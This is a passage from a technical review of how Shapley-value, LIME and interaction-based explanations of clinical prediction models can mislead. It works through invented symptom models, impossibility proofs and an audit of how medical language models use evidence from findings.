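Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, used such differences to search for interactions in the records of 245,614 Scottish patients aged over 50. They trained an opaque model to predict falls, split patients into groups (under and over 65, for instance) and tested whether the SHAP values of other findings differed between the groups. Antipsychotic drugs and previous stroke were among the findings whose values differed. The search produced 221 candidate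 pairs. Adding them all to a standard readable model raised its C-index, a measure of how well it ranks patients by how soon they fall, from 0.805 to 0.811 on patients held back for testing. The gain is small but statistically clear, so the SHAP values contained usable information about interactions. The accuracy test covered the pairs only as a group, so it doesn't show that every pair is a real interaction.

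### Probability or log-odds

Whether symptoms interact depends partly on the scale used to measure their effects. In the points model, the symptoms don't interact in percentage points, but they weaken each other's effects on the log-odds scale, where the first adds 3.06, the second 0.69 and the third 0.42. In the log-odds model, the symptoms have separate effects on the log-odds scale but reinforce each other in percentage points. Only in the triad model do they interact on both scales.

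As Padmanabhan and colleagues note, a SHAP plot can use either scale. Switching to log-odds does not distinguish the three invented models, because each symptom gets 1.39 in all of them. All three give the patient the same score, give the comparison patient the same score, and treat the symptoms alike, so on any scale each symptom gets a third of the same total. A reader also has to know which scale a plot uses, because "+1.39" on the log-odds scale means a fourfold increase in the odds, not an increase of 1.39 percentage points.

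When a model treats its findings differently, the scale can even change their ranking. Suppose an invented model gives these scores:

- 0.1% for no symptoms, for sweating alone or for palpitations alone
- 1.1% for headache, with or without sweating
- 10.1% for headache with palpitations
- 20.1% for sweating with palpitations
- 30.1% for all three

For a patient with all three symptoms, sweating gets 10.0 percentage points and headache gets 5.5, but on the log-odds scale headache gets 2.2 and sweating gets 1.4. Headache alone raises the risk from 0.1% to 1.1%, which is only one percentage point but an elevenfold increase, so it counts for much more on the log-odds scale. Both rankings are valid, and a clinician who wants to know how many patients per hundred have the disease would use the percentages, while one who thinks in likelihood ratios would find the log-odds more familiar.

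### The choice of comparison patients

The comparison patient in the main example had none of the symptoms. If the comparison patient instead has a headache, as almost everyone in a headache clinic does, headache gets zero points in all three models because both patients have one. In the triad model, sweating and palpitations then get 3.0 points each. Headache is still necessary for the score of 6.1%, but the explanation gives it no credit.

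Christoph Molnar, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, subtitled a 2025 post about this effect "why height doesn't matter in the NBA". Height strongly affects whether someone becomes a professional basketball player, but comparing a player only with other professionals hides this effect because nearly all of them are tall.

Software usually compares the patient with a whole group and averages the results. Suppose that 30 of 100 comparison patients have a headache and no other symptom, and that the other 70 have no symptoms. For a patient with all three symptoms, the explanation of the triad model's score then assigns 1.4 points to headache and 2.3 each to sweating and palpitations. The model treats the three symptoms identically, and headache gets fewer points only because it is more common in the comparison group. A clinician who saw these points would probably conclude, wrongly,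 that the model gives headache the least weight.

For a rare disease, a common symptom will therefore tend to get a smaller contribution than an uncommon one with the same role in the model. This makes some sense, because an uncommon symptom does more to set the patient apart. But it means that the contributions depend on the comparison group as well as the model, so a hospital that replaces the developer's comparison patients with its own will get different explanations from the same model. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the average patient in a dataset may not resemble a typical clinical case, and advise against using SHAP to compare patients from different subgroups.

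### Symptoms that usually occur together

To compute v(S), the software has to score a patient with some findings left out, but most models need a value for every finding. The software commonly fills the gaps in one of two ways. The unconditional method takes the missing values from the comparison patients, whatever the patient's known findings are. The conditional method takes them only from patients who share the known findings.

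The two methods can disagree when symptoms are correlated. Suppose a model ignores sweating and gives a risk score of 4.1% to anyone with a headache and 0.1% to everyone else. In the comparison group, half the patients have both symptoms and half have neither, so the average score is 2.1%. A patient with both symptoms scores 4.1%, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 2.0 percentage points.

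- With the unconditional method, learning about the sweating changes nothing, because the software still fills in headache from the whole group. Headache gets 2.0 points and sweating gets 0.
- With the conditional method, everyone who sweats also has a headache, so learning about the sweating raises the expected score to 4.1%, just as learning about the headache does. Each symptom gets 1.0 point.

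The conditional method has given half the credit to a symptom that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues for the unconditional method on these grounds. It argues that leaving out a finding should be like intervening on the model's input, without using what the remaining findings imply about the patient. SHAP's creators, by contrast, treated the unconditional method only as an approximation to the conditional one.

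The argument for the unconditional method is convincing when the goal is to check what a model does, but the method requires scores for patients with a headache and no sweating, and the example contains no such patients. If the training records contained none either, the model's score for them could be almost anything, and the explanation would depend on that score.

Correlation also makes explanations unstable when developers retrain a model. If headache and sweating nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on headache, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on sweating. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of findings can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model puts headache first for one and sweating first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking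 that stays the same is unfaithful to at least one of the models. A ranking that leaves the two symptoms unranked is incomplete.

How unevenly the credit is split depends on the type of model. For boosted decision trees, the paper derives a ratio between the two findings of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one symptom would get about five times the credit of its near-duplicate. The lasso, a form of regression that sets some weights to exactly zero, can drop one entirely. A computer program has checked the proofs, which rules out most logical errors but can't show that real clinical models fit the assumptions. Whatever the exact ratio, when two symptoms are close to interchangeable, their order in an explanation may be due to chance during training.

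### LIME

LIME takes its contributions from a simple model, here a weighted sum of the findings. To fit the sum, it creates many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the original model on each, giving more weight to the copies closest to the patient's actual data.

A weighted sum has no term for a combination of symptoms, so the fit spreads the combination's effect over the separate symptoms. If LIME used all eight combinations of the three symptoms and weighted them equally, each symptom would get 2.0 points in the points model, 1.8 in the log-odds model and 1.5 in the triad model. A clinician who sees only "1.5 points per symptom" can't distinguish the triad model from a model that adds 1.5 points for each symptom.

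The fitted sum also describes the triad model badly. It gives a risk of 3.1% for the patient with all three symptoms, where the model gives 6.1%, and an impossible −1.4% for a patient with none. It accounts for only 43% of the variation in the model's scores. This poor fit is a useful warning if the software reports it. Shapley values give no such warning, because they always add up exactly.

LIME's result also depends on how much weight it gives to versions close to the patient. If it used only the patient and the versions with one symptom removed, each symptom in the triad model would get 6.0 points. That correctly predicts the effect of removing the migraine, but the three contributions total 18 points for a score of 6.1%. In the cancelling example, a fit that weights all versions equally gives both findings zero, as Shapley values do, whereas a fit to only the patient and the single-removal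 versions gives each finding −4.0. The choice of neighbourhood is a software setting that a clinician would rarely know.

### Irrelevant findings that rank first

In the examples so far, Shapley values fail to distinguish between models. A more serious problem is that they can rank the findings in the wrong order. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a finding can have the largest Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to the patient's result.

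Their proof depends on a precise definition of "irrelevant" for models with a yes-or-no output, such as an alarm. A set of findings is sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other findings take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any finding would break that guarantee. A finding is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

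One of their examples, which can be restated with symptoms, is an alarm that sounds when finding D is present together with exactly two of findings A, B and C. A patient has all four, so the alarm stays silent. A, B and C are sufficient for that result, because when all three are present, the alarm stays silent with or without D. No minimal sufficient set contains D, so D is irrelevant to the result. Yet D has the largest Shapley value, +0.17, compared with −0.12 each for A, B and C.

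D gets this value because the calculation averages over all 16 combinations of findings, which Huang and Marques-Silva treat as equally likely. The alarm can only go off when D is present, so learning only that D is present doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. D matters a lot for patients who resemble this one, although it makes no difference for this patient.

The general proof extends the same idea to any set of four or more findings. It starts with a rule that turns the alarm on only for people who differ from the patient in exactly one finding, so the alarm is off for the patient. It then adds another finding, present in this patient, without which the alarm is always off. Removing this finding would not change the patient's result, but it would turn the alarm off for all the people who had set it off, and the added finding gets the largest Shapley value.

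Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that a relevant finding can get a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a model uses finding A when finding C is absent and finding B when C is present. In a patient with all three findings, the Shapley values are 0.125 for A, 0.375 for B and exactly 0 for C, although C determines which of the other two the model uses. Adding C raises the average score in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others, as in the cancelling example.

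An existence proof doesn't show how often this happens. With five findings, there are roughly 4.3 billion possible yes-or-no rules, and the formula guarantees only that at least 15 of them have an irrelevant finding that outranks a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, so the true number could be far larger.

A follow-up report by the same group, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), looks at published models. One is a diagnostic decision tree with nine inputs, including headache, neck stiffness and petechiae (pinpoint bleeding spots in the skin). For 151 of its 768 possible combinations of inputs, or 19.7%, an irrelevant finding had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Models built from five public datasets, one about patients recovering from surgery, had the same problem in 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases tested. The 19.7% counts every possible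 combination once, however rare or implausible, so the proportion among real patients could be higher or lower.

The group also found that SHAP's estimates can be wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values for models simple enough to calculate them. The numbers essentially never matched, and SHAP almost never ranked the findings in the same order. A clinician reading a SHAP plot therefore faces both the limits of the formula and any error in the estimate.

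### Replies to the proofs

Defenders of Shapley values do not seem to have published a direct rebuttal. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023, and the reviews of it are public. A revised version of a related paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), passed review at *Communications of the ACM* and makes the same case with a small decision tree.

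The rest of the group's argument depends on its definition of "irrelevant", which has drawn an objection. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* replies that the definition has been standard in the logic of explanation since the 1990s, and that a finding irrelevant by this definition is also irrelevant by the main alternative, which considers only the smallest sufficient sets. These replies show that the definition is respectable, but not that a Shapley value should follow it.

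A defender of Shapley values can accept the proofs and still reject the conclusion. Shapley values must give zero to any finding that never changes the score in any combination. Huang and Marques-Silva take this rule to mean that a finding with no influence gets zero, and they say the values break it. But D in the alarm example does change the result for other combinations, so giving it a nonzero value doesn't break the rule. Huang and Marques-Silva count a finding as influential if it helps to guarantee this patient's result, whereas the Shapley formula measures how much the finding moves the average.

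The diagnostic tree shows why both meanings are reasonable. One of the combinations in the follow-up report is a male patient over five from a rural area with headache and coma, but without petechiae, neck stiffness, vomiting or seizures. The tree classifies him as having the disease. His age and rural location together guarantee that result, and so do his age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant to the result, but its Shapley value of −0.14 is about three times the size of the 0.04 for vomiting or for area. Elsewhere in the report, the presence of petechiae alone is enough for the tree to diagnose the disease, so their absence is evidence against the disease in this model. A clinician might well want to see that evidence, but would be wrong to take −0.14 to mean that this patient's result depended on the petechiae.

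Researchers outside the group share some of its doubts. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) observes that Shapley values are usually justified by the rules they satisfy, and that their meaning as measures of importance remains ambiguous. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither the values' mathematical properties nor their suitability for people's actual purposes fully supports their use.

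The critics have since begun trying to repair the method. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep Shapley's formula but redefine the scores to avoid the known bad cases. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still describe SHAP as provably lacking in rigour. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva proposes a corrected version called nuSHAP.

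It can help to redefine v(S) as 1 when the findings in S are sufficient for the result and 0 when they are not. An irrelevant finding then always gets zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. In the alarm example, A, B and C would get 1/3 each and D would get 0.

But this repair doesn't help with the three phaeochromocytoma models. Suppose that each model raises an alert at 1%. Any one symptom is sufficient for an alert in the points model, any two are sufficient in the log-odds model, and the triad model needs all three. A clinician who saw the minimal sufficient sets for each model would therefore know which one responds only to the combination. The redefined Shapley values, however, are 1/3 for every symptom in all three models. Any method that treats equivalent findings equally and makes the contributions add up to a fixed total will give this result, so reducing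 the sets to one number per finding loses the information about which symptoms must occur together.

### A general limit on additive explanations

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a broader version of this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every explanation method that, like SHAP, is complete (the contributions add up to the difference in score) and linear (the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations). If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at telling a user how the score responds to small changes in a patient's findings, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, or what change would alter the result.

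The theorem describes what can happen in the worst case, and doesn't show that SHAP is usually no better than a guess. If a model is close to additive on the scale of the plot, the contributions predict its behaviour well. But the explanation doesn't show whether the model is close to additive, and when doctors recognise a disease by a combination of symptoms, that is a reason to suspect it isn't.

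Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can outperform more complex explanation methods. For the patient with migraine, a single run with headache set to absent is enough. It returns a score of 4.1%, 1.6% or 0.1%, and the drop from 6.1% is how much of the original score depended on the headache.

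## Testing which combinations of symptoms the model relies on

A clinician or hospital reviewer can find out how a model uses a combination of symptoms by editing the patient's data and running the model again. Changing one finding at a time takes the fewest runs. Testing pairs takes more, and a complete test scores every combination of the patient's findings. The user does not need to know how the model calculates its score, but the software must let them edit the findings and get a new score.

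### Changing one finding

Removing headache and rescoring shows how much of the score depends on headache, but not which other symptoms are involved. Suppose a model gives 6.1% to anyone with both headache and sweating and 0.1% to everyone else. Removing headache lowers the patient's score to 0.1%, as it does in the triad model. The reviewer can distinguish the two models by removing each symptom in turn. In the triad model, every removal lowers the score to 0.1%, but this model still gives 6.1% when palpitations are removed.

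In the points model, the three drops of 2.0 points add up to 6.0, the whole difference between the patient and the comparison patient. The drops add up to 13.5 points in the log-odds model and 18.0 in the triad model. A sum above 6.0 means that the symptoms reinforce each other on balance, because removing one symptom also removes its joint effects with the others, so the sum counts those effects more than once. A sum of exactly 6.0 doesn't prove that the model is additive, since reinforcing and weakening effects can cancel out.

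The reverse test adds one finding to the comparison patient. Headache alone adds 2.0 points in the points model, 0.3 in the log-odds model and nothing in the triad model. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, subtracts this effect from the drop in score when the finding is removed from the patient. The difference is the interaction between that finding and all the others together. For headache, it is 0 points in the points model, 4.2 in the log-odds model and 6.0 in the triad model. The calculation needs only four scores per finding for each comparison patient.

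### Absent and not recorded

"No headache" can mean that a doctor asked and the patient had none, or that nobody asked. Many models that use structured records store both as a zero, so a reviewer can't test the two cases separately. A language model's prompt can distinguish them. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, point out that deleting "no chest pain" from a prompt makes the finding unavailable but does not assert that the patient has chest pain. To learn how a model uses "no chest pain", a reviewer should therefore try three edits: delete the statement, replace it with "chest pain: not specified", and replace it with "chest pain present".

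The way findings are hidden from a model can change the result considerably. Liao and colleagues counted suspicious combinations of findings in 200 cases, first deleting the hidden findings and then marking them "not specified". For the language model BioMistral, the count fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case, so most of the suspicious combinations depended on the deletion. For another model, Qwen, it fell only from 2.38 to 2.17.

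A blood pressure can't be absent, so the software has to substitute another value. The unconditional and conditional methods of choosing that value can again give different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they made.

### Changing two findings

Removing one symptom at a time misses symptoms that can substitute for each other. Doctors often use criteria such as "at least two of the following", and a model can learn such a rule. An invented "two-of-three model" gives a risk score of 6.1% to anyone with at least two of the three symptoms and 0.1% to everyone else. If a patient has all three, removing any one leaves the score at 6.1%. A reviewer who stopped there would conclude that the model ignores all three symptoms, but removing any two lowers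 the score to 0.1%.

The starting point matters as well. A reviewer who adds pairs of symptoms to the comparison patient will find nothing in the triad model, because its score is 0.1% with none, one or two of the symptoms. Starting from the patient with all three, the same number of runs reveals the combination. The joint effect of headache and sweating, with palpitations still present, is the full score, minus the score without headache, minus the score without sweating, plus the score without either:

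6.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 6.0 points

Oh uses this version to find the partner of an interacting finding.

### Scoring every combination

With three symptoms there are only eight combinations, so a reviewer can score them all. The interaction formula then separates the effect of each group of symptoms from the effects of the smaller groups inside it. For a set of findings S,

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

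The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. The score v(T) means the same as in the Shapley formula. The signs alternate with the size of T, which subtracts the effects already attributed to smaller groups. Game theorists call I(S) the Möbius transform or the Harsanyi dividend.

For the log-odds model, the calculation on the probability scale goes as follows:

1. Headache alone: 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 points.
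2. Headache and sweating: 1.59 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.89 points.
3. All three symptoms: 6.10 − (3 × 1.59) + (3 × 0.40) − 0.10 = 2.43 points.

The three single effects, three pair effects and one triple effect add up to 6.0 points.

| Effect in percentage points (invented) | Points model | Log-odds model | Triad model | Two-of-three model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each symptom alone | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
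| Each pair | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 6.0 |
| All three | 0 | 2.43 | 6.0 | −12.0 |

The four models have different profiles, although each symptom's Shapley value is 2.0 in all of them. The triple effect in the last column is −12.0 because the three pairs alone would add 18 points, but having all three symptoms raises the score by only 6. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that having all three lowers the risk.

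On the log-odds scale, the log-odds model no longer has any interactions, but the points model now has an interaction of −2.38 for each pair of symptoms and 2.10 for all three together. A report of an interaction is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale.

The size of a pair effect also depends on which patients are used for comparison. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses an example model that gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If a patient with both symptoms is compared with someone who has neither, the whole 80 is a pair effect. If the patient is instead compared with a group in which all four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 20, and knowing about the fever alone raises it to 40. The formula then gives 20 to fever, 20 to cough and 20 to the pair,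 so most of the increase above the average is attributed to the symptoms separately.

### Interaction indices

A full breakdown quickly becomes too long to report, so researchers have devised indices that cover only pairs, or groups up to some other chosen size, and divide the effects of larger groups among the ones they keep. The best known are the SHAP interaction values introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, which cover only pairs. Each pair's value is its joint effect averaged over different sets of other findings already present, and the rest of a finding's Shapley value is its "main effect". *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a later paper on the method, used these values in a model of mortality to separate out the part of blood pressure's contribution that depended on age.

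The Shapley–Taylor index leaves the effects of smaller groups as they are and assigns everything larger to the largest groups it reports, as *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains. If it stops at pairs, the triple effect goes to the three pairs in equal parts. Applied to the invented models, the two indices give these values:

| Invented model | SHAP interaction values: each symptom | SHAP interaction values: each pair | Shapley–Taylor: each symptom | Shapley–Taylor: each pair |
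|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Triad | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Two-of-three | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the triad model, SHAP interaction values give headache a main effect of −1.0. Headache by itself doesn't change the risk score, though a clinician would naturally take this value to mean that it lowers the risk by one point. The value is negative because it offsets the pair values, which total 9.0 points when only 6.0 are available.

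The two-of-three model causes a more serious problem, because its SHAP interaction values are identical to those of the points model and show no interaction, even though one symptom alone never changes its score. Each pair's joint effect is 6.0 points when the third symptom is absent and −6.0 when it is present, so the average is zero. The Shapley–Taylor index detects the interaction but gives the two-of-three model the same values as the triad model, even though a patient with only two of the symptoms would score 6.1% in the two-of-three model and 0.1% in the triad model.

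Faith-Shap is another index, whose values are those that best reproduce the model's scores under a particular weighting. Its values, calculated with the formula in *InstaSHAP* (2025), equal the SHAP interaction values for all four models. In the triad model, its best fit predicts a risk of −0.9% for a patient with one symptom and 1.1% for a patient with two, although the model gives both patients 0.1%.

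All these indices give the exact interactions if the user allows groups as large as the total number of findings. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), whose free software package *shapiq* calculates many such indices, describe the choice of maximum group size as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. If doctors recognise a disease by a triad of findings, pairs are too small to show the interaction among all three.

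### Findings that substitute for each other or switch each other off

An interaction value gives the strength and direction of a joint effect, but the same value can come from opposite rules. Oh illustrates this with two functions that work like alarms. In clinical terms, suppose that half the comparison patients have finding A and half have finding B, independently. One alarm sounds if a patient has either finding, and the patient has both. Another alarm sounds only if a patient has both, and the patient has A but not B. The interaction between A and B is −0.25 in each case:

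- Either finding is enough: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
- Both are necessary: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

A clinician would act differently in the two cases. If either finding is enough to trigger the alarm and the patient has both, correcting a mistaken A won't turn it off. If both are necessary and the patient has only A, the alarm is off, but a pending test for B could trigger it.

Oh separates the cases by also measuring the effect of the patient's other findings without A. If they produce much of the effect that A lost, he labels A "redundant", and otherwise "gated". He tested these labels on three kinds of model trained on simulated data. The labels were right for 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones, whereas the sign and size of the interaction values never distinguished the two. The same labelling worked about as well with Shapley interaction values, so the improvement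 comes from the extra comparison and doesn't require Oh's interaction measure.

The labels add information on real data too. Of the pairs of findings with nearly the same SHAP value, 45% to 57% had different labels, although Oh compared only the roughly one in four values with a clear, confident label. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself. Its interaction with the rest of the patient's data also changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, which a single contribution for smoking would hide.

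### An audit of five language models

Liao and colleagues applied the interaction formula to language models that choose a diagnosis from a list. They tested five openly available models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards: Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBioLLM-8B, MedGemma-4B, BioMistral-7B and Med42-8B. They took 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset that stores symptoms and medical history as separate fields, and 200 each from CupCase and MedCase, which contain narrative case reports. For each DDXPlus case, they selected eight findings, kept the rest of the case fixed, and gave each model all 256 combinations of the eight, for a total of 640,000 prompts across the five models. The narrative cases had six findings each.

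Because these models don't output a calibrated risk, Liao and colleagues used a margin as v(T), the log-probability the model assigns to the option letter of one diagnosis minus that of its strongest competitor. They then calculated I(S) for every group of up to three findings and added up the absolute values of the large ones. They called this total "interaction strength", though it also includes the effects of single findings.

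On DDXPlus, groups of three accounted for more than half of this strength. The paper compares the full search with two cheaper ones:

| Largest group tested | Combinations scored per case | Interaction strength kept | Clinically invalid uses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Two findings | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Three findings | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The table shows that testing findings one at a time would have missed every invalid use the reviewers confirmed. The last row had to be 100% and 11 of 11, because the 11 invalid uses came from the three-finding search. Nobody looked for invalid uses among groups of four or more findings, so the table can't show that three are enough.

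To identify those 11, five medical reviewers with PhD training judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model had produced them or how the software had classified them. All five agreed on 77% of the items before discussion. After discussion, they rated 111 interactions as clinically valid, 8 as questionable and 11 as invalid. A strong interaction therefore doesn't usually indicate an error. Evidence for pneumonia should make a model less likely to choose asthma, and two findings that convey the same information should add less together than the sum of what each adds alone. Competition and cancellation of this sort made up 47.1% of the interaction strength on DDXPlus, and the reviewers rated none of the 40 examples they checked as invalid.

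All 11 invalid uses came from 20 interactions that the software had flagged because a negative finding increased support for a diagnosis. In some, "no recent travel" raised the margin for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. In others, details about a rash, or about skin that was not peeling, supported an inguinal hernia or influenza. Liao and colleagues deliberately sampled many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often such errors occur.

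Diagnostic accuracy didn't reflect these differences in how the models used evidence. OpenBioLLM was the most accurate on DDXPlus, at 74.0%, but ranking the five models by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by the strength of clinically sensible support.

### From a suspicious interaction to a changed diagnosis

An invalid interaction may have no practical effect, because a finding belongs to many groups. The change in score after removing a finding equals the sum of I(S) over every group that contains it, so other terms can offset an implausible positive one. Liao and colleagues found that in one hernia case, skin details took part in interactions that supported the hernia diagnosis, but deleting them raised the margin for hernia by 2.25 and left the diagnosis unchanged.

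Family history of myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that causes muscle weakness, had a much larger effect. Removing the phrase that named the disease lowered Qwen's margin by 9.50, meaning the probability of that diagnosis fell roughly 13,000-fold relative to its closest competing diagnosis. Qwen still ranked the disease first. BioMistral's margin fell by 6.13, and its first choice changed. The family history is relevant, but a clinician would hardly give it that much weight.

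A larger set of removals and rewordings on 86 cases gave weaker results. Changing the travel statement had a strong effect in 11.6% of tests on cases where the audit had flagged it, and in 5.6% of tests on comparison cases. Changing skin details had a strong effect in 29.3% of tests on the flagged hernia cases and 32.1% on other flagged cases. Liao and colleagues present this as the stronger result, but the rate was also 27.8% in the comparison group with little sign of interaction, which contained only five cases. The experiment therefore can't establish that the flagged skin interactions made these models more sensitive to the edits.

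The scoring method itself may create some of the interactions. The margin depends on the strongest competing diagnosis, which can change as findings are added or removed. When it changes, even a model that added up evidence separately for each diagnosis would show interactions. An interaction of three findings also combines eight scores, so small effects of wording in each prompt can add up. To address the wording problem, Liao and colleagues kept only interactions that remained when they reworded the prompt, reordered the options and replaced findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them. In a separate set of 300 suspicious interactions, this left 120 and raised the share that reviewers confirmed as invalid from 55% to 80%.

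The two reviews found different rates of invalid interactions among those that weren't suspicious. The review of 130 interactions found none among the 110 outside the suspicious group, but the later review found that 10% of 100 randomly chosen, unsuspicious interactions were invalid. The audit is good evidence that testing findings one at a time can miss cases where the model misuses evidence, but it is much weaker evidence of how common that misuse is.

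### How to divide a joint effect: a heart-disease example

The formula gives one number for the joint effect of a group of findings but doesn't show how much each finding contributes. Shapley values divide that number equally. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) allows an unequal division for measurements that can change gradually, such as cholesterol. The method moves each measurement from one patient's value to another's in small steps, records how much the joint effect grows at each step, and averages over the possible orders of the steps. For example, if the joint effect is x₁ × x₂² and both values rise from 0 to 1, an equal division gives each measurement half. With enough small steps, Aumann-SHAP gives a third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, because squaring x₂ makes the effect grow faster.

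Belahcen and Mussard applied Aumann-SHAP to a model trained on data from 303 patients. They compared a patient without heart disease with one who had it, and looked at the joint effect of cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a change on the exercise heart tracing. Dividing this effect equally gives each feature +0.0034. Aumann-SHAP instead gives cholesterol −0.0044, heart rate +0.0069 and the tracing +0.0077.

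They warn that the wrong sign could direct treatment at the wrong target. But the whole joint effect is only 0.0103, about one percentage point if the output is a probability, and the example involves a single pair of patients. The negative number is only cholesterol's share of the three-way effect. It leaves out cholesterol's own effect and its effects in pairs, so it doesn't show whether lower cholesterol would raise or lower this patient's score, let alone the risk of disease. A reviewer could check the effect on the score by rerunning the model with the lower cholesterol value.

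The proof that the division approaches a fixed result as the steps get smaller assumes a smooth model. It doesn't apply to the model in this example, which consists of decision trees, whose scores jump at thresholds. A symptom that is only present or absent allows just one step, so the method returns the equal division and adds nothing for headache, sweating and palpitations.

### Limits of testing combinations

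The number of combinations doubles with every additional finding, so sixteen findings have 65,536. The ward model of Brown and colleagues has 55 inputs, which give about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Scoring them all at a thousand per second would take more than a million years. Limiting the search to groups of up to three reduces this to 27,776 combinations and about half a minute. For models made of decision trees, the algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues calculates pair values exactly without listing every combination. Other programs estimate the values from a sample, and *SPEX* (2025) extends the search to language models with many inputs. However fast it runs, a search for pairs does not test larger groups.

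Many of the edited patients could not exist, and the model's scores for them may be unreliable, as they are with the unconditional method. Substituting values only from similar patients is a possible remedy, but it made the search for the true interacting pairs less precise when Oh tried it on simulated data with correlated findings. A reviewer can still count how many real patients resemble each edited one and give little weight to scores for edited patients that resemble no real patient.

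A model can also contain an interaction that doesn't exist in the disease. Oh trained models on simulated data in which the findings had purely additive effects, and still measured small interactions with his method. The risk is greater for rare diseases, because few training patients have the full combination. If 0.5% of patients with high blood pressure have a phaeochromocytoma and 24% of those have the classic triad, a training set of 10,000 such patients contains about 12 people with both the tumour and the triad. For a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and an equally common triad, even 100,000 patients would include only two or three. The formula would calculate the model's triple effect exactly, but that effect could reflect the peculiarities of those few people. Developers can check whether the effect persists by retraining the model on different samples of patients. Some readable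 models avoid part of this search because their equations list the pair terms.

The list of effects can also be too long to read. Three symptoms produce seven effects, eight findings produce 255, and the 55 inputs of the ward model have 1,485 pairs. Showing only the largest effects shortens the list but may leave out the combination that matters for a rare disease. Clinicians can often avoid this problem by choosing the combinations in advance. For atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a reviewer could take a typical patient and score all eight combinations of the three defining findings being present or absent, to see whether the model responds to the triad or to one of its parts.

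## Finding out what the model learned from its records

Rerunning a model with edited findings shows how its score changes, but not why the model learned to respond that way. Models learn from medical records, which reflect what doctors suspected, which tests they ordered and how they treated each patient, as well as the disease itself. Clinicians therefore need to know where a model's associations came from, which a list of each finding's contribution to the score doesn't show.

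### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks ranked patients much better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

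Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

A faithful explanation would not have protected these patients, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 6% die after intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on the records gives a patient with asthma a score of 6%, and an additive explanation assigns −5 percentage points to asthma. The explanation is faithful because removing asthma from the patient's data raises the score to 11%. The score is also calibrated, as long as doctors keep sending these patients to intensive care. But if the hospital starts treating everyone who scores below 8% as an outpatient, the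 patient goes home with a 20% risk of dying.

The project's researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct the rule by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the neural networks, but rejected those models because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

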